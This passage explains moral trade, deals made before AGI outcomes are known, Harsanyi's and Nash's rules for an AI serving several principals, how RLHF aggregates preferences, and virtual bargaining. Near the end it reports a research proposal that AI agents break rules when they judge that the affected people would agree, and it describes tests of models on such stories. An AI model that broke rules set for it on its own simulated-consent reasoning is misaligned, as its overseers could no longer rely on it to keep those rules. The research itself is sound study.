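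Groups may care about different places, for instance. Suppose two groups each own half of every one of a hundred regions of space. The first group places 90 per cent of all value in the home region, and the second values all the regions equally. If each group uses only its own halves, each gets 50 per cent of what it values. If they trade so that the first group owns all of the home region and the second owns the other 99, the first gets 90 per cent and the second gets 99 per cent.

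Groups can also trade when they differ in patience or tolerance for risk. A group that wants to help people alive today needs resources soon, and a more patient group can supply them in exchange for a larger amount later. Even an advanced society may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could take the galaxies it is sure are unoccupied and leave a larger number of doubtful ones to a group that minds the risk less.

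Some resources can serve both views at once. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a *hybrid good*. If it gave each group 80 per cent of what it could achieve with all the resources, both would prefer it to an even split. The cooking stoves that appealed to both of the banker's moral theories worked the same way.

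A minority can also buy what it wants if the majority can provide it cheaply. Suppose 5 per cent of people, with 5 per cent of all resources, care about the welfare of digital minds, and treating those minds well would cost everyone else about 1 per cent of what they own. The minority could cover the cost with about a fifth of its resources.

### When there is little to trade

These gains shrink if both groups hold *linear* views, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and neither cares where or when it gets them. Swapping one galaxy for another then achieves nothing, and if the groups want different things, each extra galaxy for one means one fewer for the other.

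A hybrid good could still help them, but only if the percentages it gave the two groups added up to more than 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely, because the most efficient way to produce what each group values will probably be very specific. If the most efficient way to produce bliss leaves no room for wisdom, a mixture might give each group only 10 per cent, and both would rather divide the galaxies.

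Supporters of a linear view can therefore expect to end up with little more than the share of resources they start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would then make up only 1 per cent of people with linear preferences. The rest might want endless copies of themselves or more galaxies than their rivals. Great wealth could increase their number, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend what is left on wants that can never be fully satisfied.

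People with similar moral views can also have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but serve different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer can trade with the environmentalist, giving way on nature in return for help with worship. The believers have less to offer each other because they want the same resources for worship, and no act of worship serves both gods. People who agree on nearly everything already benefit from each other's spending, so small gains from trade do not always mean a bad outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more worried because they think even a slight disagreement about the ideal future could make people lose most of what they value.

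Political polarisation also makes such trade harder today. Pelc argues that trade is easiest when people feel strongly about one issue and are nearly indifferent to the others. As opinions on climate, religion and vaccines line up with party loyalty, opponents have fewer issues on which either can give way with little sacrifice, and fewer neutral charities that both would give to.

### Deals that depend on uncertainty

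Some deals are possible only while nobody knows what will happen. A homeowner, for example, can't insure against a fire that has already happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work. AGI could bring sudden wealth or a sudden shift of power, and people who wait to see the result can no longer insure against it.

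In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob face two equally likely futures, one much richer than the other. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units in the rich future and she will pay him 8 in the poor one.

| | Rich future | Poor future |
|---|---|---|
| Each of them without a deal | 100 | 10 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 |

Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, and the deal raises her expected holding from 55 to 66 units. Bob is risk-averse, and his utility is the logarithm of what he owns. His prospects are worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units without the deal and 35.5 with it. If Annie's payment stays at 8, both prefer the deal before they know the outcome as long as Bob's payment is between 8 and 44. Once they know the outcome, the one who would have to pay has no reason to sign.

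Forethought sees the largest gains in a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. With logarithmic utilities, each country values this gamble at only 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. Together they need 200 units to be as well off as under the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. If both then learn that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus falls to 6,016. At 99 per cent it is 879. Forethought proves that, in this model, waiting for news reduces the expected surplus whatever the current odds. But the gain depends on each country caring less about additional resources the more it has. If both had linear preferences, a guaranteed half would be no better than the gamble.

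People could also make deals that depend on the answer to a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain theory of value is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben agrees about the odds but values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units of resources. Suppose Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. Trading with many people like Ben could multiply her original impact by about nine. That is roughly the limit, because she would then be staking all her resources on an outcome with a one in ten chance. Ava and Ben would also need someone to decide whether the theory is correct, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both trust.

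### Safeguards and the case for waiting

The argument for waiting is that people may sign away enormous resources before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each worth a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake could be permanent in an economy where AI does most of the work and people can no longer rebuild their wealth by working.

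Forethought favours allowing some early deals, with safeguards:

- A test of whether the parties understand what they are signing.
- A way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.
- A cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, for instance 10 per cent.
- Limits on how the winners may use what they gain, such as a ban on building weapons.

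Each safeguard has a drawback. Under a 10 per cent cap, Annie could promise Bob at most 1 unit in the poor future. If he paid 5 units in the rich future, both would gain less than a fifth as much as before. Cancelling deals is riskier, because the losing side will always be tempted to describe bad luck as bad judgement. If judges accept this too often, nobody can rely on the insurance. The cap looks like the best of these safeguards, because it limits the damage from a mistake without anyone having to decide afterwards whether a mistake was made.

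Enforcement is harder for countries than for Annie and Bob, because a country that wins a decisive advantage no longer has to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Forethought proposes that the two countries grow in step, so that neither can ever gain a decisive advantage, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that would punish a breach. Both ideas need reliable inspection, but a country might develop the decisive technology in secret. For private deals, courts in most common-law countries will not enforce promises of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

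### People who cannot trade

Even with perfect enforcement, moral trade serves only views whose holders have something to offer. If a few people control nearly everything, many moral views may have no representative among them, and the correct one could be missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as a major obstacle to a good future. Another obstacle is majority rule, since a majority could ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values above all else. The minority might gladly have offered something in return for permission, but the ban prevents that trade. Threats can also destroy value even when every view has a representative, as the earlier discussion of executed threats showed.

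Ord accepts that a trade may make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it, or even by the correct moral standard. He thinks such losses are unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views trade, because most trades will also please some outsiders. This argument is weaker when large groups do not trade.

Some of those affected by a trade can never take part in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that past victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, which chickens cannot do. Future designers could create digital minds that never complain, however people treat them, and people who do not yet exist cannot object. The interests of all these groups count in a trade only if someone with resources cares about them. In the deal between Victoria and Paul, no one would pay more than $500 to spare the animals. That limit came from Victoria's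 budget and her concern for animals, and would have been the same if the animals had suffered twice as much without her knowing.

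## One AI system acting for several principals

Victoria and Paul each controlled their own conduct, but people who share one AI system, such as a family with a household robot or the millions who use the same chatbot, need a rule for what it should do when they want different things. These people are the system's *principals*, the people or groups on whose behalf it acts. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few plausible assumptions, the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

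### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument can be put in terms of four assumptions:

- Each principal ranks lotteries in line with the axioms of expected utility.
- The system ranks lotteries in line with the same axioms.
- If every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the system. If some principal also strictly prefers it, the system does too.
- The system and its principals agree on how likely each outcome is.

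It follows that, apart from an arbitrary constant, the system's utility is

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂,

with positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The third assumption means that the system must be indifferent whenever all its principals are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. Now take a coin toss between two outcomes. Each principal's utility for the toss lies halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes, and by the second assumption the system's utility must lie halfway too. The same holds for every other lottery, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) behaves this way. The Nash product does not, which is why it ranked a coin toss between James's two causes above giving everything to either.

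A designer who rejects the weighted sum must therefore let the system either overrule the principals when they all agree or violate an axiom of expected utility. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, so someone still has to decide how much each principal counts.

### Nash's rule as a weighted sum

In the fund example, Nash's rule gives the first party two thirds of the money. The same division maximizes

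0.866*x* + √(1 − *x*).

At that division, if a tiny amount of money moves to the first party, the second loses 0.866 units of utility for every unit the first gains, so weights of 0.866 on the first party's utility and 1 on the second's balance the gain and the loss. In general, every point on the frontier of a convex feasible set maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. In any single problem, then, a system that follows Nash's rule behaves like one that follows Harsanyi's with suitable weights.

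Nash's rule and a fixed set of weights give different divisions when the options change. Suppose the donor adds a pound for every pound that the second party receives, so that its utility becomes √(2(1 − *x*)). Nash's rule still gives the first party two thirds of the original fund, but the weights that match this division are now 1.22 and 1. A system that kept the old weights would give the first party only one third, because each pound from the fund now raises the second party's utility by more.

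The principals can avoid the conflict by bargaining once, over a plan that covers every situation. If they think the donor is equally likely to add money or not, Nash's rule applied to whole plans gives the first party 78 per cent of the original fund when the donor adds nothing and 56 per cent when the donor adds money. This plan maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights of 1.06 for the first party and 1 for the second. The first party's expected share is two thirds, the same as when they bargain afresh each time, while the second party's expected utility rises from 0.697 to 0.707. Bargaining can therefore supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. But nobody can list every situation in advance, which is the same difficulty Jenny faced with her moral theories.

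### Fair lotteries

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores whether people get a fair chance. Suppose a system must give the only available kidney to one of two patients who need it equally. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have the same total. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Diamond concluded that the independence axiom behind this result is reasonable for one person's choices but not for society's. Nash's rule also favors the coin toss, since it is the only option where the product of the patients' expected gains is above zero.

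Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. His defenders add that a preference for tossing a coin is unstable. Once the first patient has won the toss, giving that patient the kidney is still the option the system ranked below a toss, so it should apparently toss again. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. The losing child cannot demand another toss, because he has had his chance. A system could reason as the mother does if it considered the chances people have already had as well as future outcomes.

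A follower of Harsanyi can also count the lottery's benefits, such as preventing favouritism, as part of the outcome. When the totals are equal, maximising the sum permits a toss anyway. The dispute matters when a toss would reduce the expected total. If the first patient would benefit slightly more, maximising the sum requires giving her the kidney, whereas Diamond's view could still favour a toss. A system that makes thousands of such choices could shut the same people out every time if it always favoured whoever benefits slightly more, so Diamond's objection has considerable force there.

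### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth assumption fails whenever principals disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the rule that replaces the fixed weights. Critch had derived the same rule earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

Suppose two principals start with equal weights. The first thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and the second thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. An efficient plan maximizes half of the first principal's expected utility plus half of the second's, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The part of this total that concerns rain is

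0.5 × 0.9 × (first principal's utility if it rains) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (second principal's utility if it rains).

If it rains, the system should therefore act on weights of 0.45 and 0.05, or 9 to 1. If both principals treat the days as independent and keep their forecasts, a second rainy day makes the ratio 81 to 1, and a dry day then returns it to 9 to 1. In general, each principal's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability that principal assigned to everything the system has observed. If the principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay the same, as in Harsanyi's result.

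Critch and Russell illustrate the appeal of this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself. Both prefer a plan that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan and only 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the plan, because its choice does not depend on the colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and splits the cake if her weight is in between.

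The robot is in effect settling a bet. If Alice and Bob were only 60 per cent sure of their colours, the bet would be worth 18 to each and they would rather split. But small disagreements can add up. Suppose one principal gives rain a 60 per cent chance every day, the other gives it 50 per cent, and it rains on 60 days out of 100. The better forecaster then has 7.5 times as much weight as the other, even in decisions unrelated to the weather.

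### Whether the loser would still accept the system

If the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing, although a split would have given him 20. He has some reason to accept this, because he agreed to the plan knowing Alice's forecast and would have got the whole cake if he had been right. Critch and Russell note that such plans help negotiations only if the principals will still honour them after the bets are settled. Their model gives the principals no control once the system is running, whereas real principals can often switch it off, retrain it or go to court.

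A smaller bet may still work if either of them can stop the robot after seeing the cake, leaving both with something worth 10. The robot could toss a coin to decide whether to split the cake or give all of it to whoever was right. Whoever was wrong would expect 10 and so have no reason to stop the robot. At the outset, each would expect 23.5, which is still better than a certain split.

A deeper reason to doubt the plan is that Alice and Bob's agreement depends on at least one of them being wrong. Alice expects more than 20 from the original bet only if she thinks the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one third, so no single probability makes the bet good for both. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so the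 disagreement cannot come from ignorance of the other's view, though it could come from stubbornness. If a system could show its principals evidence that settles the question, it would usually serve them better by doing that first.

### What pairwise choices hide

Chatbot developers usually have no list of their users' utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns scores that predict their choices. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version, the *reference model*. A single set of scores has to represent everyone, but LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can pursue one group's aims perfectly and still be misaligned for others.

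Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A, 40 per cent prefer response B, and everyone always picks their favourite. The reward model then scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the reference model gave the two responses equally often, light training with a penalty for departing from that model leaves A with a 60 per cent chance. Cutting the penalty to a fifth of its strength raises this to 88 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 98 per cent, so a modest majority can end up deciding almost every answer.

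The comparisons also fail to show how much anyone cares. These two populations produce exactly the same data:

| | Majority's utilities for A and B | Minority's utilities for A and B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense minority | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Intense majority | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The averages treat the two groups' utilities as comparable, as most of this research does. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for instance, takes average utility as the right target for a reward model. By that standard, B is better for the first population and A for the second, but A wins 60 per cent of comparisons in both. The same win rate could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently, so that no minority prefers B.

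Inconsistent choices can, however, carry information about intensity. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, someone who values two responses at *u* and *v* picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u* − *v*))),

where β measures how closely choices follow utility. With β = 5, a person with a gap of 1 picks the favourite 99 per cent of the time, and a person with a gap of 0.1 only 62 per cent. In the population with the intense minority, B would then win 62 per cent of comparisons and training would favour it.

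With more than two responses, the result depends on what else people compare. Anand Siththaranjan and others showed in 2023 that reward learning resembles an old voting rule, the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a reward model that can give each response its own score ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the data. For example, suppose response A beats response B 60 per cent of the time, and we add C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A also beats C 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C always, so its average is 70 per cent. B now outranks A, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. This is a practical concern because language models produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe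 a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones in the data, but someone must then decide which responses count as similar.

Real reward models cannot set each response's score independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Such a ranking violates the efficiency requirement that Nash's and Harsanyi's rules share.

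### How much average utility training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use *distortion* to measure how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. Distortion is that best average divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

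They prove that some loss is unavoidable when each person makes a single comparison, even with unlimited people. Their proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. In an example with β = 5, 20 per cent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, and the majority rejects it only 62 per cent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other response. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data don't distinguish A from the others.

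The table gives the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison, and an upper limit on the distortion of RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With at least three responses, RLHF's actual worst-case distortion is higher than that minimum.

| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
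| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The penalty can make RLHF much worse. In an example with β = 5 and three responses, 97 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the other 3 per cent value only B, at 1. B beats C in 3.6 per cent of comparisons, and A beats C in 3.2 per cent. If C appears 150 times as often as A or B in the data, these comparisons dominate, and the reward model ranks B above A. This does no harm if the chatbot can give C. But if the reference model almost never produces C, the penalty effectively limits the options to A and B, and training favours B, which has an average utility of 0.03 instead of A's 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case grows exponentially with β, and that it has no limit under some ways of choosing which pairs people compare.

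These are worst cases with contrived populations. They show what the method cannot guarantee, but give little evidence of how badly a typical chatbot serves its users. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) does report that averaged reward training systematically serves minority preference groups less well, though it leaves tests on the data behind commercial systems to later work.

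### Three alternatives as algorithms

Vincent Conitzer and others argued in 2024 that developers should be deliberate in choosing a rule for combining feedback and should draw on voting theory to do so. The main candidate rules differ in what they maximize.

**Maximin.** MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, aims at the group that is worst off.

1. Sort the annotators into groups by their choices, and fit a reward model to each group.
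2. Let the chatbot answer a batch of prompts, and calculate each group's average reward.
3. Adjust the chatbot to raise the lowest of these averages while staying near the reference model, then repeat.

**Nash welfare.** This method shares the first two steps but changes the third.

1. Fit a reward model to each group and calculate each group's average reward, as before.
2. Subtract the reward that the group would get at its fallback, for instance from the reference model.
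3. Adjust the chatbot to raise the sum of the logarithms of these gains, weighted by group size, then repeat.

Each group's reward is then weighted by the group's size divided by its gain so far, so a group that has gained 0.1 gets five times the weight of an equally large group that has gained 0.5. Subtracting the reference model's reward is essential because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards and leave the zero arbitrary. But if training starts from the reference model, every gain is initially zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the first adjustments must help every group.

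**Nash learning.** Nash learning from human feedback does without reward scores.

1. Train a model to predict how often people would prefer one response to another.
2. Let the chatbot and an opponent, usually a version of itself, answer the same prompt.
3. Adjust the chatbot to win more often, and continue until no permitted opponent would beat it on average.

If majorities prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, Nash learning produces a mixture of all three instead of an arbitrary winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee in the table above, with or without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the reference model.

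The choice of method matters even in the 60/40 example. For the population with the intense minority, if people always pick their favourite and the chatbot can give only A or B, the methods lead to these results:

| Method | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| RLHF with almost no penalty | 100% |
| Nash learning with no penalty | 100% |
| Largest average utility | 0% |
| Maximin | 45% |
| Nash welfare, with a fallback of 0 for both groups | 0% |
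| Nash welfare, with each group's worse response as its fallback | 60% |
| Nash welfare, with an even mixture as the fallback | 50% |

Nash learning gives the minority nothing here, because more people prefer A to B. Under Nash welfare, the result depends as much on the fallback as on the formula. If the fallback is an even mixture of A and B, any change would hurt one group, so the chatbot keeps the even mixture.

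The two methods based on groups also need better data. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Taking one person from each half, the values have the same sum for both responses, but their product is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. With one comparison per person, no method can tell which response has the higher product, because an evenly divided population looks the same as an indifferent one. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, so asking each annotator a second question may be part of the remedy.

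### Tests with groups

Maximin can work poorly for the minorities it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for a minority as the minority's share of the data shrank. A small group supplies few comparisons, so training relies on a poor estimate of what the group wants.

*APPA* (2026) compared ways of combining the scores of several groups, using three small models and survey questions on which eight countries' populations hold diverse opinions. In one version of the task, training with a rule that adjusts the countries' weights along the way raised the worst-served country's alignment score from about 0.66–0.72 to 0.81–0.84. In a harder version, this rule also served the worst-served country better than training on the lowest score alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*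 (2025) similarly found that an adaptive rule did more for the worst-served group than averaging. Training on the lowest score alone may fail because the training signal then comes from one group at a time, though neither result proves this.

A chatbot that knows something about its users can also give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for overlapping groups, such as parents and people over a certain age. The method keeps one mixture of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted combination of the mixtures for their groups. After each comparison, it updates every group the user belongs to. In the long run, each group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole.

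The first test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, with one comparison generated per person. The second used 1,497 artificial respondents, built from a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas. The figures give the distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single mixture for that group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
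|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In these tests people always chose the option they had rated higher, but the advantage remained when choices were noisy. With β = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for the groupwise method and 1.27 for Nash learning. However, Brodkey and colleagues selected the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, and neither test involved training a language model. Personal answers also avoid the conflict instead of settling it, which doesn't work when one decision affects several people. Alice and Bob's robot has only one cake to divide, and a chatbot's policy on helping with dangerous requests affects people other than the user.

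### Which methods use a disagreement point

Nash learning finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum game between two versions of a chatbot. It has only its name in common with Nash bargaining, since no principal has a veto or a disagreement point to fall back on. Maximin also lacks a disagreement point, unless its designers first subtract from each group's payoff what the group would have had anyway.

Some methods have real disagreement points, but the parties are parts of a training problem. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes an approach that treats several tasks as parties bargaining over each change to a shared model, which stays unchanged if they fail to agree. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead treats the errors that training should reduce as the parties. Its method starts with a competitive phase and uses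 the errors at that phase's equilibrium as the fallback for a second phase, which maximizes the product of the improvements. This resembles Nash's model of threats, in which competition also sets the disagreement point. Singh and colleagues' model for proposing divisions does take two negotiating parties' fallbacks as input, but it does not train a chatbot on preferences.

In other papers, bargaining has less to do with agreement. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining in dividing credit for a response's score among its parts. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs after people with different tastes have selected among them. When the tastes are far apart, the share of outputs that suits each group approaches the group's weight in the selection. Maximizing a weighted Nash product with a fallback of zero gives the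 same shares, but the training process arrives at them without any agreement among the groups.

A bargain between the people themselves would need more information than developers usually collect. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that a mediator who knows only which direction each party wants to move in cannot always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The reference model is the obvious candidate for a disagreement point. RLHF already penalizes the chatbot for moving away from it, but the penalty limits the overall change and does not guarantee any group what it had before. In the coffee test, both methods that served everyone the same mixture raised average utility above the untrained level while making several groups worse off. A disagreement point at the untrained mixture would have let those groups block the change, but it would also have preserved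 any advantages the starting point gave to others.

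## Simulated agreement among people who are not present

Most decisions that affect several people are made without negotiation, because there is no time or because some of those people cannot be reached. In *virtual bargaining*, someone works out what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate, and acts on that. For example, suppose an employee has a report due to his supervisor at five o'clock. His wife goes into labour at three and he cannot reach the supervisor, but he is sure the supervisor would accept the report late, so he leaves for the hospital.

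The idea comes from research by Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater on how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Both can see that the first player would never agree to B, so both choose A. A also has the larger total, 19 compared with 12, but in other games people did not simply choose the largest total.

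### The blue house

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, applied virtual bargaining to the question of when people may break a rule. In their main story, a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Suppose the stranger will pay $10,000 but wants an answer today, and the neighbour is away. Hank can go through four steps:

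1. List the people affected. These are Hank and his neighbour.
2. List the options. Hank can refuse, paint the house and keep the money, or paint it and give the neighbour a share.
3. Estimate each person's stake. Hank thinks his neighbour would want at least $4,000 to put up with the paint and have the house repainted.
4. Ask what they would settle on. If Hank hands over *t* dollars, he gains 10,000 − *t* and the neighbour gains *t* − 4,000. Both prefer any payment between $4,000 and $10,000 to a refusal, and the Nash solution is $7,000, which leaves each of them $3,000 better off.

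Under the rule against altering other people's property, Hank should refuse the stranger's offer. But the rule protects owners, and this owner would gladly waive it for $7,000, so Hank should paint the house and pay him that amount. If the stranger offered only $1,000, no payment to the owner would satisfy both him and Hank, and Hank should follow the rule. If Hank paints the house and keeps all the money, he cannot defend himself by citing the deal the owner would have accepted, because that deal included a payment to the owner.

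The first step, identifying who is affected, can be hard. People across the street will have to look at a bright blue house, so Hank has to decide whether to include them. Levine and colleagues leave open who counts as affected and how to weigh people whose interests directly conflict.

### What people said about Hank

In the first experiment, 360 online participants judged ten requests for Hank to damage his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. Each participant saw one offer to Hank, either a sum between $100 and $1 million or a threat to kill his son. Another 100 people estimated the least that Hank would accept for the same damage to his own property. Participants were more willing to let Hank go ahead when the offer was larger, and less willing when the damage would require more compensation.

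Yet 59.7 per cent judged every request they saw to be wrong, leaving aside the threat to Hank's son, which most people thought justified the damage. The offer and the damage both still affected the judgements of the other 123 participants. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the strict majority may also have imagined a negotiation, but expected the neighbour to be outraged or cared more about upholding rules in general. This reply could protect the theory from almost any result, but they also suggest a way to test part of it. If researchers told the strict majority that the neighbour would be happy to accept the damage and the money, people who had expected outrage should change their answer, but not those who follow the rule for its own sake.

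Participants also said how much Hank would owe his neighbour if he accepted. Many chose half the money. Others chose roughly the cost of the damage, or the whole offer when it was less than that cost. Someone who wanted only to maximize total welfare would have no reason to match the payment to the damage, and someone who only cared about the neighbour would have no particular reason to choose half.

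A mixture of these two motives could still explain the answers, so the second experiment changed the story. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, and had also read about Carol, whose house someone else had repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42.3 per cent wanted Hank to accept the offer and give money to Steve alone, and none wanted him to give it to Carol alone. Another 41.7 per cent wanted him to refuse, and only 1.8 per cent wanted the money to go to charity, where it would probably do the most good. These answers fit virtual bargaining, but they also fit the ordinary rule that people should pay for damage they cause.

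The third experiment separates these explanations better. It described the neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or as so protective of his house that he would probably refuse even a deal that left him better off. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive, but in a second with 582, participants were clearly more likely to want Hank to accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. Hank would cause the same damage in both versions, so the neighbour's likely consent must have mattered. Participants also seem to have had the actual neighbour in mind, rather than an ideal one who accepts every good deal.

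### Ideal agreement and cheaper substitutes

Imagining a negotiation before every decision would take up the time that rules save. Levine, Chater and colleagues build a general theory of moral thinking around this problem in *Resource-rational contractualism*, published online in 2024. *Contractualism* is a family of views on which an act is right if the people affected would agree to it under suitable conditions. A *resource-rational* thinker works harder only when a better answer is worth the effort. According to the theory, the ideal is the bargain that rational people would strike, and people approximate it with methods that take less work.

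People can save effort by agreeing on something they can reuse, or by imagining or remembering an agreement instead of negotiating. Combining these gives nine methods:

| | For one case | For how much each person's welfare counts | For a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | A citizens' assembly debates one question | A health body decides how to share out its funds | A legislature passes a law |
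| Someone simulates a negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Asking what an act would imply about how much one values another person | Asking what would happen if everyone did the same |
| Someone reuses an earlier result | Following a precedent | Applying fixed weights to people's welfare | Obeying a rule |

Psychologists usually treat obeying rules and adding up welfare as rivals. On this theory, both are shortcuts to agreements, which would explain why people revise a rule when circumstances change. They return to negotiating, which takes more effort, even if they only imagine the negotiation.

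Levine and colleagues use the Nash solution to illustrate the ideal. If ten tokens are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another, the solution gives each person five. They also claim that it gives more food to a larger person who needs more of it for the same benefit. The token example shows that this is not true in general, because the person who gets less from each token receives no extra tokens. The claim also requires assuming that people reach a point where more food does them no good. Suppose a smaller person is full after four portions and a larger person after eight, and each portion benefits a person equally until they are full. The Nash solution then divides ten portions into four for the smaller person and six for the larger. But it divides six portions equally, which leaves the larger person hungrier.

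### A test on language models

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should choose among the same methods. A system that treated rules as shortcuts to agreements could interpret each rule by its purpose. For example, it might let a car carrying medical staff pass a sign reading "emergency vehicles only", but stop an ambulance whose driver was visiting a friend.

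They tested the idea on four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed the prompts on 130 stories about Hank, then used 240 new stories in which an AI agent could achieve something by breaking a rule. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one side. In the 120 hard ones, it would do slight harm and benefit everyone concerned. Each model answered yes or no under four prompts:

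- The minimal prompt asked for a moral recommendation and gave no method.
- The rule prompt told the model to find the most obvious concrete rules, such as "don't steal", and apply them. If no rule applied, the action was permissible.
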